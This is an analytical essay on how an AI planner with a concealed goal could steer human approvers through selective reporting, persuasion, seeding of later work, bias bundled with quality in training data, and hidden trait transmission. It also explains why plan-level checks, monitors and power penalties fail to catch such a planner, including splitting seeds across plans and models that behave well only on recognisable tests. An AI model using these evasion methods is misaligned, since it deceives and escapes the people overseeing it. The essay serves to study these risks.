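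Another experiment tested how the systems choose which of several completed attempts to develop or report. Researchers should make this choice using training and validation data and save the test data for one final check. If they pick the attempt with the best test score, luck inflates the score they report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five attempts, one of which had the best score on every measure, then reversed the order of the test scores and left the other scores unchanged. They ran 200 trials under each condition. The AI Scientist v2 chose the attempt with the best training and validation scores in 82 per cent of trials before the reversal and 31.5 per cent after it. It never chose the worst attempt on those scores before the reversal, but did so in 49 per cent of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose the best attempt in 78.5 per cent of trials before the reversal and 43.5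 per cent after it.

Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of performance measures. Given two equally valid measures, Agent Laboratory reported only the one listed first in its instructions in all 20 runs, even when it made the results look worse. Both systems sometimes used part of a dataset, or made up new data, without saying so in the paper. The selection by test score probably comes from the systems' internal scoring rules, which have access to the test results, so no hidden aim is needed to explain it.

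The most useful finding for an approver is that access to logs and code makes flaws easier to detect. Luo and colleagues had another AI model audit research projects for four kinds of flaw, using 200 projects for each, half of them flawed. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is about as good as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time, but it still raised a false alarm on 30 per cent of the sound projects. The researchers had inserted some of the flaws by hand, and they warn that their methods may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs. Even so, logs reduce the approver's uncertainty about what the planner knew, and a planner that omits information benefits from that uncertainty.

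### Advisers with hidden incentives

Whether such a report works also depends on who reads it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants discussed hypothetical decisions with an adviser based on GPT-4o. The decisions were either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or personal matters, such as handling a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants read a description of all four options and rated them before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

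One adviser tried to help the user. A second had a hidden instruction to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. The figures below are percentages of decisions.

| Adviser | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the good option | Personal: moved to a harmful option | Personal: moved to the good option |
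|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3 | 31.7 | 12.8 | 28.2 |
| Hidden goal | 61.4 | 5.3 | 42.3 | 11.7 |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6 | 4.4 | 41.5 | 13.0 |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (62.3 per cent for the hidden goal and 35.8 per cent for the neutral adviser), but the table's figures fit the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report.

Adding a list of tactics to the hidden goal made no significant difference to these rates. Most participants found the advisers with hidden goals helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13 per cent of participants whose adviser had a hidden goal but no list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

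This is only partly a test of selective framing, because the adviser with the list of tactics made up information in 3.9 per cent of its replies about purchases and promoted bad options, whereas the hospital planner promotes an adequate design. But the participants had accurate descriptions of all the options in front of them, and the conversation still changed their choices. Giving an approver the full facts alongside the planner's account may therefore not be enough.

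Telling people about the steering as it happens seems to make it much less effective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. For 238 of them, an added interface interrupted after the agent's third reply to warn that the agent could be manipulative. It also labelled replies that used tactics such as flattery or false urgency, and named the hidden incentive behind them. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the interface moved 3.3 points towards the belief the agent promoted, compared with 15.3 points for people without it. The experiment didn't test the warning, the labels and the named incentive separately, so any one of them might account for most of the difference.

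An approver couldn't use this interface as built, because its labels came from the agent's own plan. Before writing each reply, the agent recorded which tactic and incentive it would use. When the researchers tried to infer these from the conversation alone, an AI classifier agreed with human annotators at a rate close to chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The labels also covered tactics that appear in the text, so such a system would have nothing to highlight if a planner left out one trial result and used no flattery.

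### The number of claims

Emphasis can work through sheer quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped to pick the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

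The AI systems lost their lead when the researchers made them write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters. Unrestricted, they averaged 294 words a reply and about 37 checkable claims a conversation. When held to replies of about 55 words and a delay of about a minute and a half, they made about 12 claims and tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

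Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were very poor at noticing when their partner was making things up. A planner may therefore lose little persuasiveness by sticking to the truth. It can give the board thirty accurate points in favour of Format A and five against, and the number of points may sway the board. A page limit would restrict this, and having someone else write the explanation might too.

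When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would matter in a long political campaign, but a board votes only once. If the board signs the contracts the same afternoon, the hospitals will use Format A even after its members return to their earlier opinions.

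In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and an AI system instructed to encourage giving raised them by 21.3 pence.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) found no such effect on donations. Of the 572 participants analysed, about 420 decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the rest served as human advisers. People who had talked to ChatGPT-5.5 gave £25.80 on average, those who had talked to another participant gave £28.30, and those without advice gave £30.40. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the evidence that AI advice had no effect compared with no advice was weak. Participants still rated the AI much more trustworthy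 and convincing than the human advisers.

The two donation experiments used different charities, sums and models, but the most important difference is probably the adviser's aim. Maier and colleagues told their adviser to discuss the decision, but not what outcome to seek. When they asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it largely adapted to the users, and the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. The result is good evidence that trusted AI advice doesn't automatically change what people do, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the adviser is trying to change it.

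### From lay participants to expert approvers

In all four of these studies of persuasion and advice, the recipients were members of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues used experts as persuaders but did not test whether an AI system could persuade experts about their own field. The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to how a hospital board would respond.

The effects on a board may be smaller. Sabour and colleagues chose purchases that needed little expertise and removed the brand names, so participants relied almost entirely on the descriptions and the adviser. A board has staff, outside contacts and weeks to deliberate. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. The difference between the two groups is small. These figures compare AI with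 human persuaders, so they don't show how much knowledge protects people from persuasion in general.

Skill in reasoning does not protect an approver from a well-chosen trial, because the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example reasons perfectly and is still persuaded. The closest evidence on expert reviewers is Miao and colleagues' study, in which people with statistical training passed most of the AI analysts' reports. Those reviewers were looking for mistakes, and a report can be selective without containing any.

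Expertise is more useful when it includes knowing what evidence should exist. An engineer who has moved hospitals to a new records system would expect the report to include a trial of searches across hospitals, and would ask why it was missing. Nobody on the health authority's board has that experience, and for a sufficiently advanced plan, perhaps nobody anywhere would. An expert can also help before the planner starts, by writing the required trials and measurements into the brief. The board would then know to expect those results and could treat a missing one as bad news.

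## Shaping the conditions that later work builds on

After the board approves the plan, other people work from it for years. Contractors write software to fit its data definitions, staff learn from its training manual, and another health authority may ask for a copy. Seeding means putting something into the current deliverable that influences later work in a chosen direction. The hospital planner could do this with example files. The brief asks for code to convert old records, and good code comes with worked examples. If every example uses Format A, contractors who extend the code will probably follow the pattern, and so may engineers in other regions who borrow it.

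A seed differs from a biased choice in that it changes plans other people or systems have yet to write, rather than the plan in front of the board. One item can be both. Putting fourteen hospitals on Format A settles the format there and gives suppliers a reason to support Format A elsewhere. Earlier choices can also influence later ones within a single program, much as VIBench's coding models often kept their first provider in later, unrelated files.

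Honest planners also leave things for later work to build on, so an example file isn't by itself evidence of a concealed goal.

### Why early content can matter more than late content

A Pólya urn is a simple model of copying. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. If red balls represent health regions that use Format A and blue balls represent regions that use Format B, each new region copies the format of an existing region picked at random.

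If the urn holds n balls and r of them are red, the expected share of red after the next draw is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n.

The first term covers drawing a red ball and the second covers drawing a blue one. Their sum equals the present share, so the expected long-run share is the share at the start. With one ball of each colour, it is 1/2. Adding one red ball before the first draw raises it to 2/3. If the red ball is added when the urn holds 50 of each colour, the expected share rises only to 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent. Raising it to 2/3 at that stage would take 50 extra red balls.

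The expected share hides a lot of variation, because the early draws are mostly luck and the urn then preserves them. So it also helps to know how often red ends up with more than half:

| Urn before the extra red ball | Expected long-run share of red | Chance that red ends up with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 66.7% | 75% |
| 5 red, 5 blue | 54.5% | 62% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 50.5% | 54% |

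The urn model exaggerates the value of an early start because it assumes that every region copies the others. Suppose instead that one region in ten ignores the others and is equally likely to choose either format. The share then returns to 1/2 in the long run, whatever anyone did at the start, but slowly. With one extra red ball at the start, the expected red share is still about 59 per cent when the urn holds 1,000 balls. If half of the regions ignore the others, it is about 51 per cent at that size.

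So a seed has much more influence when later workers copy it than when they decide afresh. People copy much of a plan's content without much thought, including templates, field names and default settings. An approver who divides their attention among items according to cost will tend to skip these.

### Whether early choices lock in

Economists call this dependence on early events path dependence. The standard example comes from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learnt the keyboard layout that offices owned, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. David argued that this kept QWERTY in use long after the mechanical reasons for it had gone, even though supporters of the rival Dvorak layout claimed it was faster.

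Brian Arthur modeled the idea formally in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, adopters arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. They differ in which one suits them, and they also gain from using whatever earlier adopters chose.

In a version with invented numbers, half of all regions would value Format A 3.5 points above Format B if nobody else used either, and the other half would value B 3.5 points above A. Each region that uses a format makes it worth one more point to everyone. Until one format leads by four regions, each new region follows its own preference. After that, even regions that would have preferred the other format join the leading one, so the lead can only grow.

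If the formats start level, each has an even chance of winning. Format A's chance rises to 5/8 if one region has already chosen it, and it is certain to win if four have. Once Format B leads by ten, one more region choosing Format A doesn't change the outcome. A planner that chose Format A in the first four regional plans would therefore settle the format for every later region, including those that would have been better off with Format B.

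Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often lock in inferior standards. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard's superiority was poor, and pointed out that somebody can usually profit by helping people switch to a better standard. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) separates several claims that the QWERTY story combines. History may lead to one of several equally good outcomes, or to one that turns out badly though nobody could have known this at the time. Neither means that the market failed. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt a third claim, that people often get stuck with a standard they could have known was worse and could have avoided.

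Their criticism implies a limit to the harm a seed can do, because hospitals would have good reason to pay for a way out if Format A turned out to be much worse. But the hospital planner doesn't need the kind of lock-in they dispute. The critics accept that history can determine which of several about equally good options is adopted, and the two formats may be about equally good. Their remedy also works best when somebody owns the losing standard and can afford to subsidise the switch. Nobody owns either format, so a region that regretted Format A might have to organise the change itself.

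### When AI output helps to build AI

A hospital plan reaches later planners only indirectly, when somebody copies it, but at a company that develops AI, a model's output can go straight into the next model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

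These are the company's own figures, and its own models made the ratings behind the second one. AI systems could also write most of the code without making most of the decisions. But even if the true figures are much lower, AI systems now write some of the code and run some of the experiments that produce their successors. A seed in that work could reach those successors directly, without first being copied by the rest of the world.

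### Bundling a bias with quality

Developers often train language models on comparisons. The model writes several answers to a request, a person or another model says which is better, and a reward model learns to predict these verdicts. Training then pushes the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out two weaknesses. The model under training writes the answers being compared, and the comparison records which answer is better but not why. If the model's best answers also contain some bias, training will reward the bias along with the quality.

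They deliberately built a model that behaves this way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on artificial examples to respond to requests containing "can you" in one of two ways. About half the time, it was supposed to give an accurate, safe answer that repeatedly mentioned "AI". Otherwise, it was supposed to give a poor answer without the word. The instructions for writing the poor examples called for harmful advice without warnings.

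GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 requests, and Hahm and colleagues paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.21 per cent of pairs only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. When GPT-4.1 compared two versions of much the same answer, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself. But the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the version with "AI" 76.9 per cent of the time.

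Training the model further on these verdicts raised the share of its answers that mentioned "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00 with both of the standard training methods tested. A milder procedure, best-of-N sampling, leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of N answers. Picking the best of 16 raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60.

People judged the answers much as GPT-4.1 did. Twenty recruits each picked the best and worst of four answers to each of 50 requests, which gave 993 usable results. In 36.05 per cent of these, the answer picked as best was biased and the one picked as worst was not. The reverse happened in 1.31 per cent.

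The trigger phrase was unnecessary. A second model, which bundled quality with the keyword on every kind of request, showed a larger effect. For comparison with its results, if a biased answer always beat an unbiased one, the best of N answers would be unbiased only when all N were, so the bias rate would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the rate for a single answer.

| Answers to choose from | Measured bias rate | Rate if biased answers always won |
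|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The measured rates are close to the calculated ones, so choosing answers for quality explains most of the rise in bias without assuming that any judge made a mistake. Hahm and colleagues also tried four reward models from other developers. In matched pairs, all four scored the answer with the keyword lower, but the bias still rose because the biased answers were better.

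The effect depends on how much better the biased answers are than the unbiased ones. In a version where they were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the bias rate from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent. In a version where the two kinds were about equally good, the rate did not rise.

A planner could tie quality to its goal in the same way. Suppose its designs all belong to the acceptable set, but those in Format A are excellent and those in Format B are only adequate. If a developer trains the next planner on reviewers' preferences among these designs, that planner will learn to favour Format A, even though no reviewer cared about the format.

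The bias can also spread to models that never had it. Hahm and colleagues trained two other small models with reward models built from the tampered comparisons. The share of answers with the keyword rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other, a much weaker effect than in the model that wrote the comparisons. In a separate test of best-of-N sampling, they took an ordinary dataset and mixed in pairs in which only the preferred answer was biased. When these pairs made up 5 per cent of the data, they raised the bias about as much as the fully tampered set did.

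The available defences mostly reduce bias but also limit gains in quality. Two reward models designed to resist this kind of error held the bias rate to 0.59 and 0.67, but the models trained with them beat the original only 64 and 70 per cent of the time. With a third reward model, the bias rate reached 1.0 and the trained model won more than 90 per cent of the time. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly. A detector that looks for two distinct clusters of answers, one scoring higher than the other, had a false positive rate of 56 per cent.

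The experimenters chose the bias and trained in the link between bias and quality, so these results don't show a model tampering with its own training to pursue a goal of its own. Hahm and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the phenomenon emerges naturally in standard training. The result does show that once such a link exists, honest judgements of quality are enough to strengthen the bias.

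### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A reviewer can see the word "AI" in an answer, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described a way for a model to pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait. The latest version of this work is *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out anything except correctly formatted numbers and trained a "student", which started as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Students of a teacher with no such instruction showed no comparable change.

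Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which earlier work had found to cause harmful behaviour well beyond coding. The teacher wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. The rate was about 8 per cent when the student was instead trained on the teacher's written reasoning on school mathematics problems, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless. Some of the students' answers endorsed murder or the elimination of humanity.

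The explanation seems to lie in the models' shared starting point, not in a code hidden in the numbers. Showing a model the same sequences in a prompt, without training on them, had no effect. Transmission also mostly failed between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same initial weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Cloud and colleagues prove a related theorem. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data at all, its own change Δ_S satisfies

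Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0.

The theorem means that the student's weights never move against the direction the teacher's moved, and apart from rare exceptions they move partly along with it. It doesn't establish how far they move. The large change in behaviour after full training is a separate finding, and it is the one other researchers dispute.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in open models. LoRA is a low-compute training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The "rank" sets how complex that addition can be. Transmission was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one case, a model trained under its default system prompt named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time when tested with that prompt. The figure fell to 19.9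 per cent when the prompt gave ChatGPT's name and maker instead of the model's own, and to 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent.

This is good evidence that the effect is fragile in the models Nief and colleagues tested, although they also found it for more animals than the original work had. Their title is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The strongest and most consistent results came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies to those results.

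The effect wouldn't reach a neighbouring region whose planner came from a different family of models. It could matter to a developer that trains each version of a planner on the previous version's plans, because those versions may share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues leave open which traits can be passed on, especially complex ones, and a goal about the world's data formats is much more complex than a liking for owls. A planner could also pass a trait on to its successor without trying to, and an approver could read every line of the plans without finding anything wrong.

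### Measurements made for a known purpose

Plans also contain measurements that other people will rely on. The hospital planner might score how ready each hospital is to move, and the authority might later use those scores to judge how well Format A performed. Small biases in the scores would then affect a decision the planner took no part in.

Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, tested whether a model's measurements change when the prompt states their purpose. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of calls in which large American companies discuss their results with investors, and asked it to score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. In one condition, they added a single sentence telling the model that the score would later help predict the company's stock return for that month, and changed nothing else.

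They measured the difference by calculating how much more the top fifth of companies by score earned than the bottom fifth. For months before October 2023, when the model's training data ends, the average monthly gap was 1.552 per cent with the extra sentence and 1.069 per cent without it. For later months, it was 2.269 per cent with the sentence and 2.239 per cent without it, which is no real difference.

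The advantage did not continue, as it should have if knowing the purpose had made the model better at reading transcripts. Cao and colleagues conclude that the extra sentence led the model to draw on patterns from its training that were related to how the companies' shares later performed. The scores, which were supposed to describe what the transcripts conveyed, shifted towards the result that the user apparently wanted to predict. Another test, with scores for competitive pressure and predictions of company earnings, gave a similar pattern.

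The evidence is limited. It comes from one small model and less than two years of returns before the cutoff, and the 0.483-point difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test. The researchers inferred the mechanism from the timing and did not observe it inside the model. The model also had no concealed goal, because the user had stated the purpose openly and the model may have been trying to help.

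Cao and colleagues recommend that people ask for such measurements without revealing what they are for. This is difficult with a planner because its brief has to include the project's goal. The authority could have a separate system score the hospitals without telling that system about the formats, though the researchers warn that a model may infer the purpose from its context.

### Seeds that keep influence and seeds that tilt an outcome

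Some seeds give the planner continuing influence over later work. For example, the planner might include a clause that requires the authority to consult it before any redesign, or write conversion code so obscure that only it can maintain it. Such influence is useful for many different goals, so planners with different goals could be expected to seek it. Other seeds give the planner no continuing influence and only make a particular outcome more likely.

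The goal swap from the definition of steering can separate them, because a planner that favoured Format B would also want a continuing hold.

| Item in the deliverable | Would a planner that favoured Format B include it too? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult the planner before any redesign | Yes | Keeps influence |
| Conversion code that only the planner can maintain | Yes | Keeps influence |
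| Worked examples that all use Format A | No, its examples would use Format B | Tilts the outcome |
| Guide for later reviews that gives most weight to something Format A does well | No, it would stress something else | Tilts the outcome |

The hospital planner's involvement ends when it hands over the documents, so it can use only seeds that bias the outcome. These may be easy to remove once somebody notices them, and a rule that every plan must be reversible might limit some of them, but people seldom revise a worked example that isn't causing problems.

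The same process can strengthen both sorts of seed. Besides the keyword, Hahm and colleagues tested nine biases. Three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, three were propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism, and three were convergent aims: self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving the model's own reasoning. Choosing the highest-scoring answers strengthened all nine. But the convergent ones were mild. For example, "acquiring resources" meant asking the user for more information or data, which many helpful assistants do anyway.

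A planner that passes its goal on to its successor is harder to classify. Bostrom counts preserving one's goals among the convergent aims, and a successor with the same goal would be useful to a planner that favoured either format. Passing on a goal is therefore convergent, although the goal itself would differ between planners. Yet the planner gains no money, access or authority, and its involvement can end on schedule. An approver who audits what the AI will hold after the plan has to decide whether "the AI" means this planner or any later system that has learnt the same goal.

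## Whether a check on convergent behaviour can catch it

The hospital plan gives the planner nothing, so the evaluating system that looks for convergent behaviour will pass it, as would a more sensitive version. The reason applies to any check that evaluates a finished plan.

### Why the planner passes when an honest one would

Call a planner honest if it has no aim beyond the brief. Some honest planners would choose Format A and others Format B. The argument then takes three steps:

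1. A check gives the same verdict on the same plan, whoever wrote it.
2. The planner with the concealed goal submits only plans that an honest planner might also have written.
3. So either the check accepts the plan and the planner passes, or the check rejects it and an honest planner with the same plan would fail too.

A check that never rejects an honest plan therefore never catches this planner.

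The board might put up with some false alarms, but they buy it very little. Suppose honest planners choose Format A half the time, and the planner with the concealed goal chooses it three times in four. This planner writes each kind of plan at most 1.5 times as often as honest planners do. Whatever the check rejects, it will catch this planner at most 1.5 times as often as it rejects honest ones. In general, if the planner writes no plan more than k times as often as honest planners do, then

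chance of catching it ≤ k × chance of rejecting an honest planner.

A board that tolerates false alarms on 2 per cent of honest plans would catch this planner at most 3 per cent of the time.

A greedier planner is easier to catch in principle. If honest planners choose evenly among 4,096 acceptable plans and the greedier one always submits its favourite, a check that rejected only that plan would catch it every time and reject one honest planner in 4,096. But the board would have to know the planner's goal to know which plan to reject. Without knowing the goal, it could reject every Format A design, which would catch every planner whose goal favours Format A, no planner whose goal favours Format B, and half of the honest ones. If the two goals are equally common, this is no better than rejecting half of all plans at random.

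The argument has limits. The planner has to predict what honest planners write, and if it guesses wrongly, it may submit a plan that no honest planner would. It also has to give up every plan outside the honest range, so a check can restrict how far the planner serves its goal without ever exposing it. If the board also asks for working notes and test logs, the same argument applies, but the imitation is harder because the planner has to produce notes and logs that an honest planner might have produced.

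### Properties of one plan and properties of a planner

Computer security researchers met this obstacle decades ago, when they tried to say what it means for a system to keep a secret. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a condition called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does with certain commands has no effect on what the second group can see. To apply the definition, take a list w of everything the users typed, delete the first group's commands, and compare what a user u in the second group sees:

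view of u after w = view of u after w without the first group's commands.

If this holds for every possible list, the second group learns nothing about what the first group did. Goguen and Meseguer pointed out that the definition also works for systems that are partly or entirely manual.

*A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) states noninterference in a form that closely fits a planner. All runs with different secrets but otherwise identical input must look the same to an observer. For the hospital planner, the secret is the concealed goal, the input is the brief, and the observer is the board, which sees the deliverable. Noninterference would mean that the same brief produces the same deliverable whatever the goal. Steering, as defined by swapping the planner's goal, violates this condition.

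Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why no rule about single runs can express noninterference. They call the record of one run of a system a "trace". A trace property is a condition that each run meets or fails on its own, such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file". For a plan, "the total cost stays under the ceiling" is the same sort of condition. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs a system could produce. Noninterference is one, because whether one run is allowed depends on what would have happened in another.

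They illustrate this with a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A narrower program that always outputs the secret bit never produces anything the first program couldn't, yet it reveals the secret every time. The brief that allows either format is like the first program, and the hospital planner is like the second. Any rule that holds for every plan the brief allows also holds for the planner's plans, since they are a selection from the same set. This restates the three-step argument. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* says that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours".

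*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) reached a similar result for guards such as firewalls, which monitor a program as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a guard can't enforce a limit on information flow exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule that implies the limit, but it may then stop harmless runs, and the strictest rule permits nothing. The board could likewise write Format B into the brief, so that the format no longer depended on the planner's goal. Honest designs in Format A would then fail, and if the board settled every open question this way, it would have written the plan itself.

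Comparing runs can expose steering that inspecting one run can't. For a planner without randomness, comparing two runs that differ only in the planner's goal would be enough. Clarkson and Schneider define a class of conditions that a fixed number of runs can refute. They prove that one can verify such a condition by checking an ordinary trace property on several copies of the system running side by side. The board can't use this directly, because it doesn't know the planner's goal and has no second copy with a different one.

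For other conditions, no fixed number of runs is enough. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. Someone who has seen all but one share has seen nothing wrong, and there can be any number of shares. A planner could similarly split a seed across regional plans, so that each board would have only one harmless piece. One region's plan might introduce an unusual field name, a second region's might include a converter that expects it, and a third's might include a manual that teaches staff to use both.

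Schneider's result doesn't cover tools that analyse a program itself, and researchers have begun to build AI agents that satisfy noninterference by construction. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for such agents and proves that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that tracks labels on data and controls what reaches the component that decides which tools to call. Methods like these might keep a supplier's confidential memo from influencing the hospital plan. They help much less with a goal that the planner learnt in training, because that goal is part of the model that reads the data and not a piece of data that somebody could label. *PACE* (2026), also about tool-using agents, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim to achieve it. One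 reason is that comparing paired runs requires an adequate model of both, and an agent's code doesn't necessarily show how the agent will choose its inputs.

The board could also test the planner on practice briefs, but a planner that recognised them could behave differently on real ones. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports building a version of the open model Llama-3 that matched a well-behaved model on standard tests but followed a different policy outside them. More tests that the model could recognise wouldn't have told the two apart. Inspecting the model itself also has limits. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain hidden features of a trained model.

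### What screening leaves behind

A check on convergent behaviour also changes which planners remain in use, because it selects for goals that don't favour keeping options open. In the simple world with a fork, two-thirds of agents with random goals go right, where they have a choice of end states. Removing them all leaves only agents whose goal is X, the one end state on the left.

Suppose an authority starts with 100 planners that have concealed goals. Sixty have goals that require money or access, and 40 have goals that the ordinary content of a plan can achieve. The check catches 54 of the 60 but can't detect any of the 40. Those 40 now make up 87 per cent of the 46 planners that remain, up from 40 per cent at the start.

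The check is still worth keeping, because it has removed 54 planners, probably including the most dangerous ones. But if it works as well the next year, it will catch only five or six, and the board might conclude that nearly all its planners are now honest when most of those with concealed goals are still there.

Training can have the same effect without removing any planner. If a developer penalises plans that seek power, a planner can raise its score by losing its concealed goal or by keeping the goal and serving it some other way, and its plans will pass the check in both cases.

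### A penalty on changes in what people can achieve

A wider check might ignore who gains and measure how much a plan changes what anyone is able to do. The best-known method of this kind is attainable utility preservation. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, designed it for agents whose instructions leave something out, such as a factory robot that nobody has told not to break the equipment. The designers give the agent a task and a list of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

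PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by SCALE removes the effect of the auxiliary goals' units. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains the ability to do many things. The penalty therefore covers a good deal of convergent behaviour. In small simulated worlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

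The board cares about what people can do, but the formula measures what the agent can do. On his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan put this problem to Turner, saying that a broken vase seems to be a loss for its owner more than for the robot. Turner replied that it is hard to quantify what a person could do, but that people's losses are limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. That limit doesn't help with the hospital planner, because the planner leaves after the handover with much the same abilities whichever format the board approves.

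A version of the penalty that is fairer to the check would use the authority's abilities instead. Here are invented scores for four things the authority might want to do:

| Ability | No new system | Format A design | Format B design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange records with regions on Format A | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Exchange records with regions on Format B | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Compare treatments across its own hospitals | 2 | 7 | 7 |
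| Change software supplier | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| **Penalty** | | **11** | **11** |

The Format A design changes the four abilities by 4, 1, 5 and 1 points, and the Format B design changes them by 1, 4, 5 and 1. Both total 11, or 0.69 after dividing by the scale of 16, so no value of λ can separate the designs. The planner only needs to influence which abilities are affected, and the penalty ignores this because it only adds up the sizes of the changes. Giving the first row extra weight would separate the designs, but only someone who already suspected a plot to spread Format A would think to do so. It would also penalise every honest planner that chose Format A.

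The penalty counts against useful changes even when the plan serves no concealed goal. Ten of the eleven points in each column come from improvements, including the one the authority most wanted, so a system that connected only half the hospitals might score better. The board could count only losses, but then a plan could increase the AI's power without being penalised.

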